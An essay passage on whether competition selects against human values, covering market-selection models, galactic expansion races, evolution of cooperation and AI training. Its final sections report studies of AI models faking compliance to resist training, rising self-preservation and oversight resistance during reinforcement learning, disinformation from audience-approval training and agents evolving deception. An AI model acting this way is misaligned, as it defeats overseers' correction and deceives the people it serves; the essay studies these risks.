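The reasoning about patience is short. Two traders with accurate beliefs will keep making deals until no further deal would benefit both. Their consumption in year t then satisfies

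u₁′(c₁) / u₂′(c₂) = K × (β₂/β₁)ᵗ

where c is a trader's consumption, u′ is how much a little more consumption would be worth to it, and K is a constant. If trader 2 is more patient, the right-hand side grows without limit. Trader 2 can't consume more than the whole economy has, so a little more is always worth something to it, and u₂′ can't fall towards zero. That means u₁′ has to grow without limit, which happens only if trader 1's consumption shrinks towards nothing.

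The index doesn't depend on traders' attitudes to risk or on what they want to consume. A music lover and a paperclip machine have the same index if they are equally patient and their beliefs are equally accurate. This supports strategy-stealing, since an end is a disadvantage here only if it makes an agent impatient or its beliefs less accurate. But impatience is a serious disadvantage. Suppose two traders with accurate beliefs start with equal wealth, and each spends a fixed fraction of their own wealth every year, as they would if doubling their consumption were always worth the same to them. If one has a discount factor of 0.99 and the other 0.98, the less patient trader's share of their combined wealth falls to 1 per cent in about 450 years.

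The trader that disappears has willingly sold its future consumption to get more now, and both sides of the trade are better off by their own standards. Someone who doesn't care about the 25th century loses nothing they value by owning none of it. The outcome is bad only for someone who cares what happens then and would have liked the music lovers to still be there.

### When the theorem fails

The theorem may fail if total resources grow too fast, because the patient trader's consumption can then rise forever and extra consumption can become almost worthless to it. Tastes then affect how traders' shares change. Suppose two traders are equally patient and have accurate beliefs, but the value of extra consumption falls faster for the second. If doubling consumption halves the value of a further unit for the first trader and quarters it for the second, then by the time the first trader's consumption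 has grown 10,000-fold, the second's has grown only 100-fold. The second trader gets steadily richer, but its share of total consumption falls towards zero.

Many ordinary human ends are at a disadvantage while the economy is growing, because they give people less reason to save. Most music lovers, for example, value a second orchestra less than the first. A machine that values its billionth paperclip as much as its first has more reason to save, and so does someone who wants as many happy lives as possible.

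Markets may also be incomplete. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a case where some traders are too optimistic about an asset and drive up its price. Traders with accurate beliefs see that it is a bad buy, so they save less and consume more. This is the best choice for them, but the optimists save more and can drive them out of the market. Markets between colonists in different galaxies would be very incomplete, because the colonists couldn't enforce contracts with each other or trade claims on most future events.

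The same survey discusses a related problem in Dutta and Radner's work on firms that pay out profits to their owners. A firm that maximises the expected value of those payments never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, and sooner or later a run of losses bankrupts it. A firm that put survival first would keep more. Similarly, an agent that regularly spends on its ends may be doing the best it can for them, but a power-maximiser with bigger reserves is more likely to outlive it.

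### Ends that can't wait

Every trader in the 2006 model consumes something, so an agent that wants an orchestra every year can survive among equally patient traders. A power-maximiser, however, might spend only to grow. In a 1992 model, also described in *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley found that a trader who saves the largest share of its wealth and divides its investments according to the true probabilities ends up with all the wealth.

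To keep up with a power-maximiser, an agent with other ends would have to save everything too. An agent that wants the universe to contain as much music as possible can do this, as long as it doesn't matter when the music is played. But a mother who wants her daughter to have a happy childhood can't invest her money for a billion years first. People who want to relieve the suffering of those alive now, or to hear a favourite singer before she retires, have the same problem. Selection for patience works against much of what people care about, though none of these ends is frivolous or irrational.

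Christiano accepts that unwanted AI systems might have an advantage if they cared more about the long term, but regards it as a one-time advantage. If people own 99 per cent of the world's resources, spend nine tenths of their share on the present, and invest the rest as well as anyone could, they hold about 91 per cent of what is available for the long term and can keep that proportion. If they invest only a hundredth of their share, they hold about half. Wei Dai objected that even a one-time advantage could make people lose much of the universe's potential value, particularly if they would decide on reflection that they should have invested much more.

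The loss happens only once if people leave the invested part alone. If they withdraw a little from it every year for concerts, their share keeps falling, and no starting share is large enough to last forever. So they need to know when they can safely start spending. If owners can easily defend what they hold, spending is safe once every resource has an owner. If rivals can still take what others hold, an agent that starts buying concerts has less to spend on defence, and it may never be safe to stop competing.

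### A galaxy for a 1 per cent gain

Carlsmith lists several ways in which strategy-stealing might fail. He worries most about a race against power-maximisers, which he calls "locusts", that would burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, because an agent that wants to keep its galaxies would expand more slowly.

The slower agent's loss depends on where the two agents are going. If they set out in different directions, the slower one reaches about 3 per cent less volume in a given time, because volume grows as the cube of distance. It also still has its galaxies, whereas the locust has burned its own.

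If the two agents are racing for the same galaxies, a 1 per cent advantage in speed can decide which one gets almost all of them. Suppose the slower agent travels at half the speed of light and the locust 1 per cent faster. At a distance of a billion light-years, the slower agent arrives about 20 million years after the locust, so it would need a head start that long to reach everything closer first. With Shulman's handicap of one part in a trillion, it would arrive less than a day late.

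The slower agent could also burn galaxies, as the locust does. Shulman expects civilisations with better ends to do this early in the race if it makes them noticeably faster, since a galaxy burned early may secure many others later. But they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached. How much they could keep depends on the number of legs in the journey. Suppose, pessimistically, that an agent has to burn every galaxy it reaches except those on the last leg. If it crosses its region in two equal legs, it keeps 87.5 per cent of the galaxies, because the outer half of the distance contains seven eighths of the volume. With ten legs it keeps 27 per cent, and with a hundred about 3 per cent.

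An agent with other ends could therefore match the locust in speed and still end up with almost nothing to use. The danger is greatest in a race of many short hops, the kind Hanson modelled, and much smaller if probes can cross most of the distance in one voyage. It disappears if burning more fuel stops helping, as Sandberg's limits on speed suggest it eventually would. Carlsmith says some people he knows are optimistic for this reason, but that he isn't an expert on the physics.

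### Does defence beat attack in space?

Reaching a galaxy first is useful only if the winner can keep it. Carlsmith is surprised by how often people confidently tell him that defence will have the advantage in space. If it doesn't, an agent with other ends would have to build up weapons to protect itself. If a locust enjoyed making weapons, the agent couldn't reach an agreement with it to limit them.

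One commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence has the advantage in most respects at perhaps 80 per cent, and concludes that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. The commenter's reason for favouring defence is that sending forces across enormous distances uses a lot of resources, so whoever reaches some resources first can protect them with a small fraction of their value.

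The same commenter also gives an argument on the other side. The most efficient structures in space might be huge and unable to dodge attacks, which would make them easy targets. Owners might then have to defend themselves by using less efficient designs, a loss that is easy to overlook. Attackers might also be able to blow up stars or collapse them into black holes.

Another possibility is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. The commenter thinks there is something like a 40 per cent chance that agents in our universe could cause it, but counts it separately because nobody gains resources from it. Another reader thought it contradictory to expect both vacuum decay and an advantage for defence. The commenter defines that advantage narrowly, as owners being able to stop others from *taking* what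 they have while using few resources. But an agent that wants to keep its forests needs protection from destruction as well as theft.

The step from 80 per cent to a 20 per cent loss also assumes that a good defence solves the problem. That is reasonable for places an agent already occupies, since even a slower agent could hold them against conquest. In a race for unclaimed galaxies, a strong defence helps whichever side is faster, because the first to arrive can keep what it takes. If a power-maximiser that hoards galaxies arrives 20 million years before the forest machine, the forest machine will never get them.

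### Scruples, dependants and persuasion

Carlsmith lists other failures that can occur even when the rival doesn't value waste. Good agents might refuse to lie or steal, while a paperclip maximiser would do both. The winning strategy might also cause harm that they want to avoid. Suppose the most efficient way to run a colony is with workers who suffer, and an agent wants above all to prevent suffering. If it copied this strategy, it could gain a galaxy but might cause more suffering along the way than it could ever make up for with the galaxy's resources.

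A scruple can also be useful. The forest machine, for example, sold ore on credit only to a machine it could trust to pay. But nobody knows whether this kind of advantage would last. Carlsmith says people often cite the success of liberal societies, but he objects that about a hundred years of history is very little evidence about every possible way of organising a society.

Caring about biological humans is another disadvantage, because the agent has to keep them fed and safe, and rivals can threaten them. While everybody lives on one planet, this could rule out many strategies, such as building so many factories that the air becomes unbreathable. Looking after humans should be a much smaller burden later on, since an agent that owned a thousand galaxies could protect the Earth with a tiny part of its resources. But a rival could still gain a great deal of influence over that agent by threatening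 the Earth.

Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion. An agent can copy a rival's advertising methods, but this won't be enough if people like the rival's message better. Power-maximisers might not benefit, since growth for its own sake is not an appealing cause, though they could lie about what they wanted.

Finally, agents that think less may move faster. An agent that stopped to ask whether its strategy caused suffering might give it up, while a careless one would carry on, even if the answer would have horrified it. If an agent reflects for ten thousand years before launching probes at half the speed of light, it reduces its reach by 5,000 light-years. That loss is trivial if nobody else wants the same galaxies, but it could be disastrous if a rival has already set out for them.

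Carlsmith admits that this list is somewhat unfair, because he can choose a different rival to illustrate each failure. Good values are almost certainly at a disadvantage against some possible value system, but a system that nobody adopts can't beat anyone. In a 1950 passage that Blume and Easley quote, the economist Armen Alchian made a similar point about firms by comparing them to runners in a race, where the fastest wins the prize even if all of them are loafing.

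There may be no single most competitive strategy. Carlsmith notes that a shark beats a gorilla in water and a gorilla beats a shark on land. If strategies can beat each other in a circle, a power-maximiser that wins in one environment may lose in another, and an agent that copies the current winner may be copying the wrong strategy.

### The price of staying the same

The burden of preventing *value drift*, or gradual change in what an agent and its successors want, is the most general item on Carlsmith's list. An agent that plans to spend its resources in a billion years needs its values to last that long. The pseudonymous writer interstice centred a 2022 essay on this problem and put the probability that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely at more than 30 per cent.

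The essay examines what the strategy-stealing reply assumes. Agents can postpone their ends only if they can make sure their future selves and successors will still share them. If ensuring this takes a lot of resources, agents that care less about it have an advantage. They can try new mind designs without checking them thoroughly, and they can send out copies without worrying whether they will stay loyal. In interstice's historical comparison, some countries founded colonies that later broke away and became very influential, so the reckless parent countries had a lasting influence too.

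But an agent that doesn't care at all about its successors' values won't have many successors like itself. Interstice therefore predicts that competition will favour an intermediate degree of stability, which varies with circumstances. This degree should be lower where there are new resources to grab or new kinds of mind to invent, because agents lose more by hesitating there and successors are harder to check.

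Under continued competition, a machine fanatically devoted to one unchanging goal, such as making paperclips, would be at as much of a disadvantage as people, so interstice thinks the future is less likely to be full of paperclips. It might resemble a world run by an unknown alien species, which interstice guesses would be about a tenth as good in expectation as one where humans stayed in control.

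One reader replied that checking a successor would take almost none of an agent's resources. An agent a thousand years from now might be taking stars apart, and could use ten times the computing power needed to be sure that its successor was loyal. It would also need to develop the theory for this only once. Interstice answered that the problem might get harder as minds become more capable. A superintelligence could probably align a human-sized mind in five minutes, but aligning another superintelligence might be much harder.

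The disagreement is about whether an agent has to work out how to check its successors only once or again for every new design. Suppose the forest machine and a careless rival start with equal resources. If the forest machine uses a tenth of its resources once to find a reliable method, its share falls from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent and stays there. If it has to use a tenth of its remaining resources on this for every new design, its share falls below 1 per cent after 44 designs. Redesign would have to stop before then for the forest machine to keep a meaningful share. It might stop, because the laws of physics limit how efficient a machine can be, and an agent that has reached the limit has no reason to replace itself.

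A power-maximiser also has to control what its successors want. If it wants power for itself, a disloyal successor is as bad for it as for an agent with any other goal. Even if it is happy for any of its successors to have power, it still has to prevent them from coming to value something else, such as music, and spending their resources on that. Its job is easier than the forest machine's, because it would accept a wider range of successors. An agent that accepted every possible successor would have nothing to check, but it could not ensure that the next generation wanted power.

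## Whether competition also creates values

In *When does competition lead to recognisable values?*, a keynote from December 2025, AI researcher Beren Millidge objects to the argument from selection. If harsh competition strips away everything except the pursuit of growth, it should have done so long ago to our ancestors, who spent nearly all of history in something close to the Malthusian condition. Yet humans care about friendship, fairness and play. Since competition produced these values, Millidge concludes that the argument must go wrong somewhere.

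The objection claims that competition produces complexity, cooperation, and things worth caring about. The evidence is strongest for complexity and weakest for things worth caring about, and a world could be complex and cooperative without containing anything that people today would value.

### Why plankton stay diverse

The sea contains an enormous variety of plankton, the tiny organisms that drift in it, even though they face about as much competition as anything does. They all need sunlight, and one patch of ocean is much like another, so one might expect one kind to have outcompeted the rest by now.

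Millidge gives several reasons. Improvements bring diminishing returns, and an organism with limited energy can't be best at everything, so different species specialise. Each new species also creates opportunities for others. The more common a species becomes, the more strongly selection favours ways of countering it in other species. This is *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a kind's fitness depends on how common it is.

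Suppose a patch of sea contains two kinds of plankton. Without disease, the fast kind would grow by 7 per cent a day and the slow kind by 3 per cent. But each kind has its own virus, which spreads more easily when its host is common. A kind that makes up half the population loses 5 per cent of its members to the virus each day, and one that makes up nine tenths loses 9 per cent.

| Fast kind's share | Fast kind's daily growth | Slow kind's daily growth |
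|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 − 5 = 2% | 3 − 5 = −2% |
| 70% | 7 − 7 = 0% | 3 − 3 = 0% |
| 90% | 7 − 9 = −2% | 3 − 1 = 2% |

The fast kind's share of the population rises until it reaches 70 per cent, and falls if it goes above that. It never takes over, although it would grow more than twice as fast without the viruses. Millidge compares this to coalition politics, where people band together against anyone about to seize power.

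Frequency-dependent selection would save the music lovers only if they did better when they were rare. But an orchestra uses just as many resources when few people want one. If power-maximisers crowded into the same few trades, music lovers might prosper in the neglected ones, but so would any power-maximiser that moved there. Selection could therefore preserve many ways of making a living among agents that all wanted the same thing. Millidge himself says that plankton presumably have no values, so they are good evidence only for the claim about complexity.

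### How cooperation can spread

Millidge argues that a group whose members help each other is much stronger than individuals who fight. The fish farms show how cooperation can spread even if nobody cares about the neighbours. When both farms ran filters, each earned 5, and when neither did, each earned 2. When only one ran a filter, it earned 1 and its neighbour earned 6.

Suppose there are many such lakes, and each owner has the same neighbour for ten years. "Polluters" never run a filter. "Reciprocators" run one in the first year, then copy whatever their neighbour did the year before. Over the ten years, two neighbouring reciprocators earn 50 each, and two neighbouring polluters earn 20 each. When a reciprocator lives next to a polluter, the reciprocator earns 19 and the polluter earns 24.

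If owners get neighbours at random and the more successful kind of owner opens more farms, reciprocators spread once they make up more than one owner in 27. Below that share, they meet each other too rarely and decline. If neighbours stay for only one year, polluters win no matter how many reciprocators there are. Rarity protected the slow plankton but puts reciprocators at a disadvantage, so cooperation may never start in a population where it would thrive once established.

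Millidge thinks many human feelings evolved to keep this kind of cooperation going. Affection holds alliances together, anger makes people punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who is becoming too powerful for the others to restrain. Societies then develop these drives into ideas such as honour, duty and justice, which children have to be taught.

People also compete to be chosen as partners. Roberts (2013), in *Competitive morality*, discusses a theory that traces fairness to partner choice, because people can leave a partner who takes too much. He argues that mutual benefit explains only part of morality, and that people also invest in behaviour that makes them attractive partners. He calls this competitive altruism.

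Cooperation has evolved independently many times, and Millidge says anyone with a pet can see that animals have something like friendship. Pets are weaker evidence than they seem, because cats and dogs are mammals like us and people have bred them for company. The cells of a slime mould also cooperate, coming together to reproduce and then dispersing, but hardly anyone would call this friendship. One commenter on Millidge's talk suggests that evolution could have produced sociable, tool-using omnivores whose social instincts were as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

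### Rules as cheap game theory

Millidge explains moral rules as a way to save effort. Stealing usually turns out badly for the thief because other people retaliate, but sometimes the thief would benefit. Working out when takes more thought than people can manage, so they follow the rule "thou shalt not steal" instead.

Suppose a trader has 1,000 chances to cheat each year. In 990 of them, customers would find out and cheating would cost the trader more than it gained. In the other ten, the trader would get away with it and gain $50 each time, or $500 in all. If the thinking needed to judge each case costs $1, finding the ten good opportunities costs $1,000, so the trader does better by never cheating. If thinking becomes ten times cheaper, finding them costs only $100, and the trader gains $400 by judging each case instead.

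Millidge therefore thinks ample computing power is one reason AI agents might not develop values like ours. They might still cooperate almost all the time and build something we would recognise as a civilisation. But their cooperation would depend on constantly calculating whether to betray each other, even if they always decided not to.

### Where AI agents might differ

Millidge lists the conditions under which he expects cooperative values to evolve. AI agents might easily meet some of them, since they could remember every past encounter and send each other far more information than people can by talking. It is less clear whether they would meet the others.

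| What cooperative values depend on | How AI agents might differ |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A few agents may become far more capable than the rest |
| Opportunities for both sides to gain | Agents with only one goal each may have little to trade |
| Cheating that others have to prevent | Agents may read each other's minds and make cheating impossible |
| Agents that remain separate | Agents may merge |
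| Too little computing power to calculate every case | Agents may have plenty |

Some of these differences would make AI agents more cooperative than people. Millidge expects that agents would cooperate extremely well if they could read each other's minds, but he thinks many human values would disappear because there would be no cheating left to prevent. He isn't sure losing those values would be bad.

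He distinguishes between being more powerful than *anybody* and being more powerful than *everybody*. Suppose one agent has 30 per cent of the world's resources and 70 others have 1 per cent each. If strength depends only on resources, the large agent could defeat any one of the others, but 31 of them together could defeat it, so it has good reason to get on with them. An agent with 60 per cent would not have this reason, because it could defeat all the others combined.

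This matters most for humans, who may have little to offer a coalition of machines. One commenter on the talk accepts that machines might develop trust, affection and play, but sees no good reason to be confident that they would extend these to humans. Another points out that competition produced kindness among humans of similar power, but that our treatment of other species is not encouraging.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes (2026) imagines a debate about future AI with humanlike social drives, and argues both sides of whether values that evolved among equals survive when one side becomes much stronger. His pessimist starts from Byrnes's own experience, which may not be typical. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. If a superintelligence were honest only for that reason, it could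 find lies that nobody could ever detect and would have no reason not to tell them.

The optimist answers that people also act out of pride, and that some care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, even though neither will expose them. The pessimist replies that such pride needs occasional support from real people, since people with unchecked power over others tend to start behaving badly. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, because he had great power in Singapore for thirty years and stayed "pretty sane and humble". Byrnes wavered for a long time about whether the problem is real.

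Merging would remove the need for trust between separate agents. Millidge points out that ancient empires stopped growing partly because a pharaoh had to rely on generals who might want to be pharaoh themselves. An AI ruler could send a copy of itself instead. This might allow a "super-mind" to form and keep growing, and agents would have a reason to join only if it offered them values they could share. (Its parts might still start reproducing for their own benefit, which Millidge compares to cancer.)

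Even a super-mind couldn't end competition everywhere. A signal takes minutes to cross a structure built around a star, and years to reach the next star. A single mind spread across both stars would think so slowly that Millidge expects it to send out separate successors instead. If their values gradually diverged, selection would again have different agents to act on.

### Wanting a friend or needing an ally

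In the strongest reply to Millidge, a commenter distinguishes wanting friendship for its own sake from acting like a friend because it is useful. An agent can be friendly for its usefulness out of habit, or it can work out each time that friendliness would help. The commenter thinks that Millidge treats values as habits that save calculation, and that such habits are much more fragile than real friendship.

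The commenter used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched as soon as somebody suggested a better one. Everyone has many habits like this, and even people who aren't very clever drop them when they stop working. So an agent that cooperates out of habit will betray its allies only slightly later than one that calculates. The commenter doesn't care whether either kind of agent survives into the distant future, but does care about real friendship.

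In the terms used here, the habit is an instrumental value and real friendship is a final one. Suppose the paperclip machine makes a habit of keeping its promises to the forest machine because it needs the forest machine's ore. Then it discovers a richer deposit of its own, and the forest machine becomes too weak to retaliate. The paperclip machine can now get more paperclips by breaking its promises, so its own reasoning is enough to make it drop the habit, even without pressure from competitors.

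An agent that values the forest machine's friendship for its own sake would instead judge a proposal to stop caring by its effect on the friendship, and refuse. Goal-content integrity protects this value just as it protects the goal of making paperclips. Only selection could then remove friendship from the population, if agents that cared about their friends grew more slowly than agents that didn't.

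Millidge's argument therefore depends on competition producing final values as well as useful behaviour. It did so in humans, who don't usually stop loving a friend who can no longer help them. But human ancestors couldn't work out all the long-term benefits of friendship, so they gained from desiring it for its own sake. A mind that can work out those benefits might cooperate equally well without that desire. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes says that evolution "did go out of its way" to give humans social instincts. He expects that, without something similar, an agent that searches for whatever achieves its goals will turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

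Even good reasoners would benefit from real loyalty in at least one situation. If agents can see each other's motives, they will prefer partners who would stay loyal even when they would gain from betrayal. The competition to be chosen that Roberts describes would then favour agents that valued loyalty for its own sake, just as the paperclip machine got ore on credit by making promise-keeping a final goal. So mind-reading, which Millidge expects to make many human values unnecessary, might also help some of them survive. But this holds only if no enforceable contract would work equally well, and it favours loyalty only towards partners worth having, which may not include humans.

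### Judging competition by the values it gave us

Alexander thought people could hold on to their values partly because they had spare resources and didn't have to compete for everything. Millidge is less impressed by spare resources because he thinks that without pressure, agents drift at random, and most random changes make them less fit and produce strange results that we wouldn't value either. The commenter who defended real friendship agrees about drift but replies that competition doesn't systematically produce goodness either, because no natural force does. In a further comment, a defender of Millidge's view concedes this and claims only that competition *can* produce goodness, as it did in human evolution.

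The human case is hard to use as evidence, because we judge the result with values that the same process gave us. The omnivores with crab-like social instincts might be equally pleased with their own evolution. Each species could think that competition had created goodness in its own case and something alien in the other's. The human example does prove that competition can produce creatures with ends besides growth, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the next creatures it produces will have ends that we would recognise as good.

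### Mitochondria and the minimal garden

Some people hope that a different kind of cooperation could keep humans involved. In the dialogue *Symbiogenesis vs. Convergent Consequentialism*, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang and plex discuss *symbiogenesis*, in which a larger organism absorbs a smaller one and both live on as a single organism. The ancestors of our cells absorbed bacteria this way, and the bacteria became mitochondria, which supply the cells with energy. Tang suggests that such a merger might be more stable than a partnership between separate agents, which could eventually end with one taking over.

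Plex, who works on AI safety, expects humans absorbed into a larger agent to become irrelevant. Because they would be "an unnecessary appendage", an agent that reduced their part in its decisions would outcompete one that didn't. The comparison with mitochondria supports plex. Our cells still have mitochondria because they need the energy, which shows that a merger can preserve a useful partner but gives no reason to expect it to preserve one that has stopped being useful.

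Plex and Tang discuss whether a rule could protect the humans, using the superintelligent Minds that run spaceships in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as an example. Plex imagines a rule that each Mind must have 100,000 conscious humans on board. If the Minds were competing for power, each would try to comply using as few resources as possible and put what it saved into the competition. Tang compares this to a rule that every good citizen must have a garden, which people might satisfy with the smallest garden that counts, perhaps with plastic plants.

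Plex adds that other Minds might know what was going on, but nobody has the authority to punish it. In the novels, by contrast, the Minds share a commitment to being good to sentient beings and would unite to stop any Mind that did something repulsive. Tang agrees that if nobody can punish neglect, whoever saves resources by neglecting their garden will win.

The Minds in plex's example cooperate in that they all obey the rule. But they want to obey it using as few resources as possible, so the humans get only what the rule spells out. A Mind that enjoyed the humans' company would look after them without a rule, though it would then have fewer resources left for competing.

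### Something to strive for

In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that competition could also preserve a sense of purpose. He is responding to Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a "solved" world where technology can provide almost anything instantly. Bostrom worries that the inhabitants would have nothing difficult and important left to do.

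Schwitzgebel doubts that such a world would stay solved. Some things are scarce whatever the technology, such as first place in a contest or control over other people. More importantly, once any lineage of AI systems can copy itself faster than its members die, its numbers will grow exponentially until it runs into limits. Even agents with no interest in reproducing will then have to compete with it for resources. Even if somebody had the technology to turn a mountain into candy, ten thousand other superintelligences would want to use the mountain for something else.

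He doesn't predict that this competition will be hostile. Evolution might favour loyalty and companionship, or mates with good artistic taste, and superintelligences might work together on vast, beautiful projects. But he thinks a future without reproductive competition would be unstable, because a single fast-growing lineage would restart the competition.

If he is right, boredom is unlikely to be a problem. But Bostrom worried about finding things to do that are both difficult and important, and competition guarantees only the difficulty. The rats on Alexander's island had to struggle to find food, and had given up art to do it. The parents who bid against each other for houses near good schools have a purpose, but only because they care about their children.

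A power-maximiser would also have plenty to strive for, since it could always want more power than it had, but people who think endless expansion is pointless won't change their minds because it is difficult. Schwitzgebel's argument is more persuasive for an agent like the forest machine. In a solved world it could have as many forests as it wanted, whereas in a competitive one it would have to defend each of them against rivals who wanted the land. That would give it a difficult task that mattered to it, provided it could keep forests and still compete.

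## AI systems trained and chosen under competition

Developers shape the dispositions of today's AI systems by adjusting them from outside during training. They then decide whether to release each model, and customers choose among the released models. Neither argument describes this process. In the Price equation, training belongs in the internal-change term, although the model doesn't have to reason its way to new ends, and the choices of developers and customers belong in the selection term.

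### How a subgoal can become an end

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers. In *reinforcement learning*, the developer has the model attempt many tasks and scores each attempt on what the model did, regardless of why it did it. The developer then adjusts the numbers to make whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely.

Suppose a developer rewards a machine for each paperclip it makes. In 99 of every 100 training runs, the machine has to collect steel, and a press then turns all of it into clips. In the remaining run, the workshop already has plenty of wire, so collecting steel wastes time. A machine that collects steel only to make clips earns the maximum reward every time. A machine that wants steel for its own sake earns the maximum in 99 runs out of 100, so training puts very little pressure on it to change. Training might even favour this machine,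 because it doesn't have to work out what the steel is for. If so, training has turned a subgoal into an end without any machine reasoning its way out of valuing paperclips.

Researchers call the general problem *goal misgeneralisation*. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) defines it as an agent pursuing something other than what training rewarded, while staying just as capable in the situations it trained on.

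Goal-content integrity doesn't prevent this, because it helps only an agent that already has stable ends, sees the change coming and can stop it. A model early in training may have no stable ends to protect, and later the developer changes its parameters without asking. The paperclip machine could refuse to become a machine that wanted only steel because its engineers gave it the choice.

A model that understood its own training could resist it by behaving exactly as the developer wanted, because its scores would then give training nothing to correct. But this would protect whatever ends the model had by then, including a love of steel it had picked up by accident.

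An experiment with a language-model agent closely resembles Yudkowsky's example of the car keys. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent moving around a grid reliably used a key to open a door that blocked the way to its goal. When the researchers removed the door, the now useless key still systematically influenced the agent's actions. They conjecture that the agent had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. This may be only a habit, as when a shopper pockets the car keys after hearing that the chocolate is gone. An agent that gave up some of its real goal to get the key would be better evidence that the key had become an end.

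A system can also mistake somebody else's means for ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may be eating them for another purpose, such as her health. Common methods for inferring what people want from the choices they make don't distinguish means from ends, and the paper shows that this leads to very bad results in certain environments. Money is a worrying case because people pursue it in so many of their choices, and an assistant that treated it as Alice's ultimate goal might keep her working until she died.

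Power could become an end in the same way if it helped with nearly every task in training. One would then expect models to seek power more as training continued. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for this in OLMo-3, an open language model, at several points during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The rate of instrumental behaviour, which includes self-preservation, acquiring resources and resisting oversight, was 25.0 per cent before this stage. It rose to 46.1 per cent near step 200, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. Measurements only up to step 200 would therefore have suggested that reinforcement learning nearly doubles such behaviour. In preliminary results, the rate for a larger version of the model fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent. But a model rarely needs money or allies to solve a problem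 with a checkable answer, so these results are weaker evidence about training on tasks where power does help.

### Training on what wins an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a model learns from an audience's approval. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. A model wrote two versions of each text, and twenty simulated people commented on them and picked one. Another language model played all twenty, using short biographies of characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

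El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, a model learned to imitate the version that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. In *text feedback*, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. Each trained model then competed against its original self on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and a further language model checked the messages for problems. These are the results for text feedback:

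| Task and model | Contests the trained model won | Problem | Messages with the problem before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
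| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the campaign speeches also became more common, as did encouragement of dangerous behaviour in the social media posts.

The paper's summary reports a 7.5 per cent boost in engagement on social media with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. Both figures are for Qwen. The engagement figure means that the trained model won 57.5 per cent of contests instead of half, while its posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 48 per thousand. For sales and elections, the summary pairs gains from one model or training method with harms from another. Some of the changes are also small. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about nine to 13 out of 1,024, and it won hardly any more sales.

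Here, a message counted as "disinformation" if it contained figures that weren't in its source. In one example, a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78. A false death toll matters, but it is much less serious than a propaganda campaign.

Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer invented figures, which suggests that competition doesn't always favour dishonesty. El and Zou also used a second audience, replacing the biographies with basic facts such as age, education and income. The models gained at least as much on average, but disinformation in the election speeches didn't rise on average, and encouragement of dangerous behaviour fell slightly. The training pushed the models towards whatever the audience liked, and the amount of dishonesty that came with this depended on the audience.

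Human volunteers also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, in 520 of 925 choices. So the gain in sales wasn't just a quirk of the simulated customers, though we can't tell from this whether the false claims persuaded people.

These results concern only behaviour, so they leave open whether either model came to want approval or lost any goal it had before. One test would be to show Qwen's posts to fact-checkers who liked only accurate figures. If the model wanted approval, it should stop inventing figures once it understood who was reading, but if it had only picked up a habit of writing vivid posts, it would keep inventing them and fail to win their approval. Neither result would show that it had given up an earlier goal.

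### Populations that copy success

*Evolving Deception* (2026) studies six language-model agents that revise their own behaviour over many rounds of competition, in 50 scenarios. The researchers compared neutral conditions with ones that guided the agents towards honesty or towards deception. They found that deception consistently emerged as the agents adapted to competition. Under sustained pressure, agents could deny that they had been dishonest, which the researchers call self-deception, though the denials might also be further lies.

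These agents change by learning, so the experiment is mostly about internal change. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to a market, because its users choose among assistants. Each of 512 simulated users starts with a preferred model and a general direction for how the model should behave. The assistants then play games with one another. In every generation, less successful users tend to copy more successful ones, and random changes introduce other combinations of model and direction. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations in each run. No combination took over completely, and the mix came to fluctuate around a stable pattern, much as the spenders could keep a third of the wealth when some of the reinvestors' copies came to like music.

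In this design, users choose assistants by how well the assistants have done for their owners. An assistant that exploits others may therefore spread even if every user would prefer a world of cooperative assistants. No user could bring about that world by changing only their own assistant, just as no fish farmer could clean up the lake alone.

### Hendrycks's argument and the breeders' reply

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens safety measures. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

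In his main example, a careful company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can do, and occasionally something more profitable, so it does better and other companies copy it. He also thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that people could read. The systems that replaced programs like it play better, but even their developers don't fully understand them. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, though a system nobody fully understands may still have ends.

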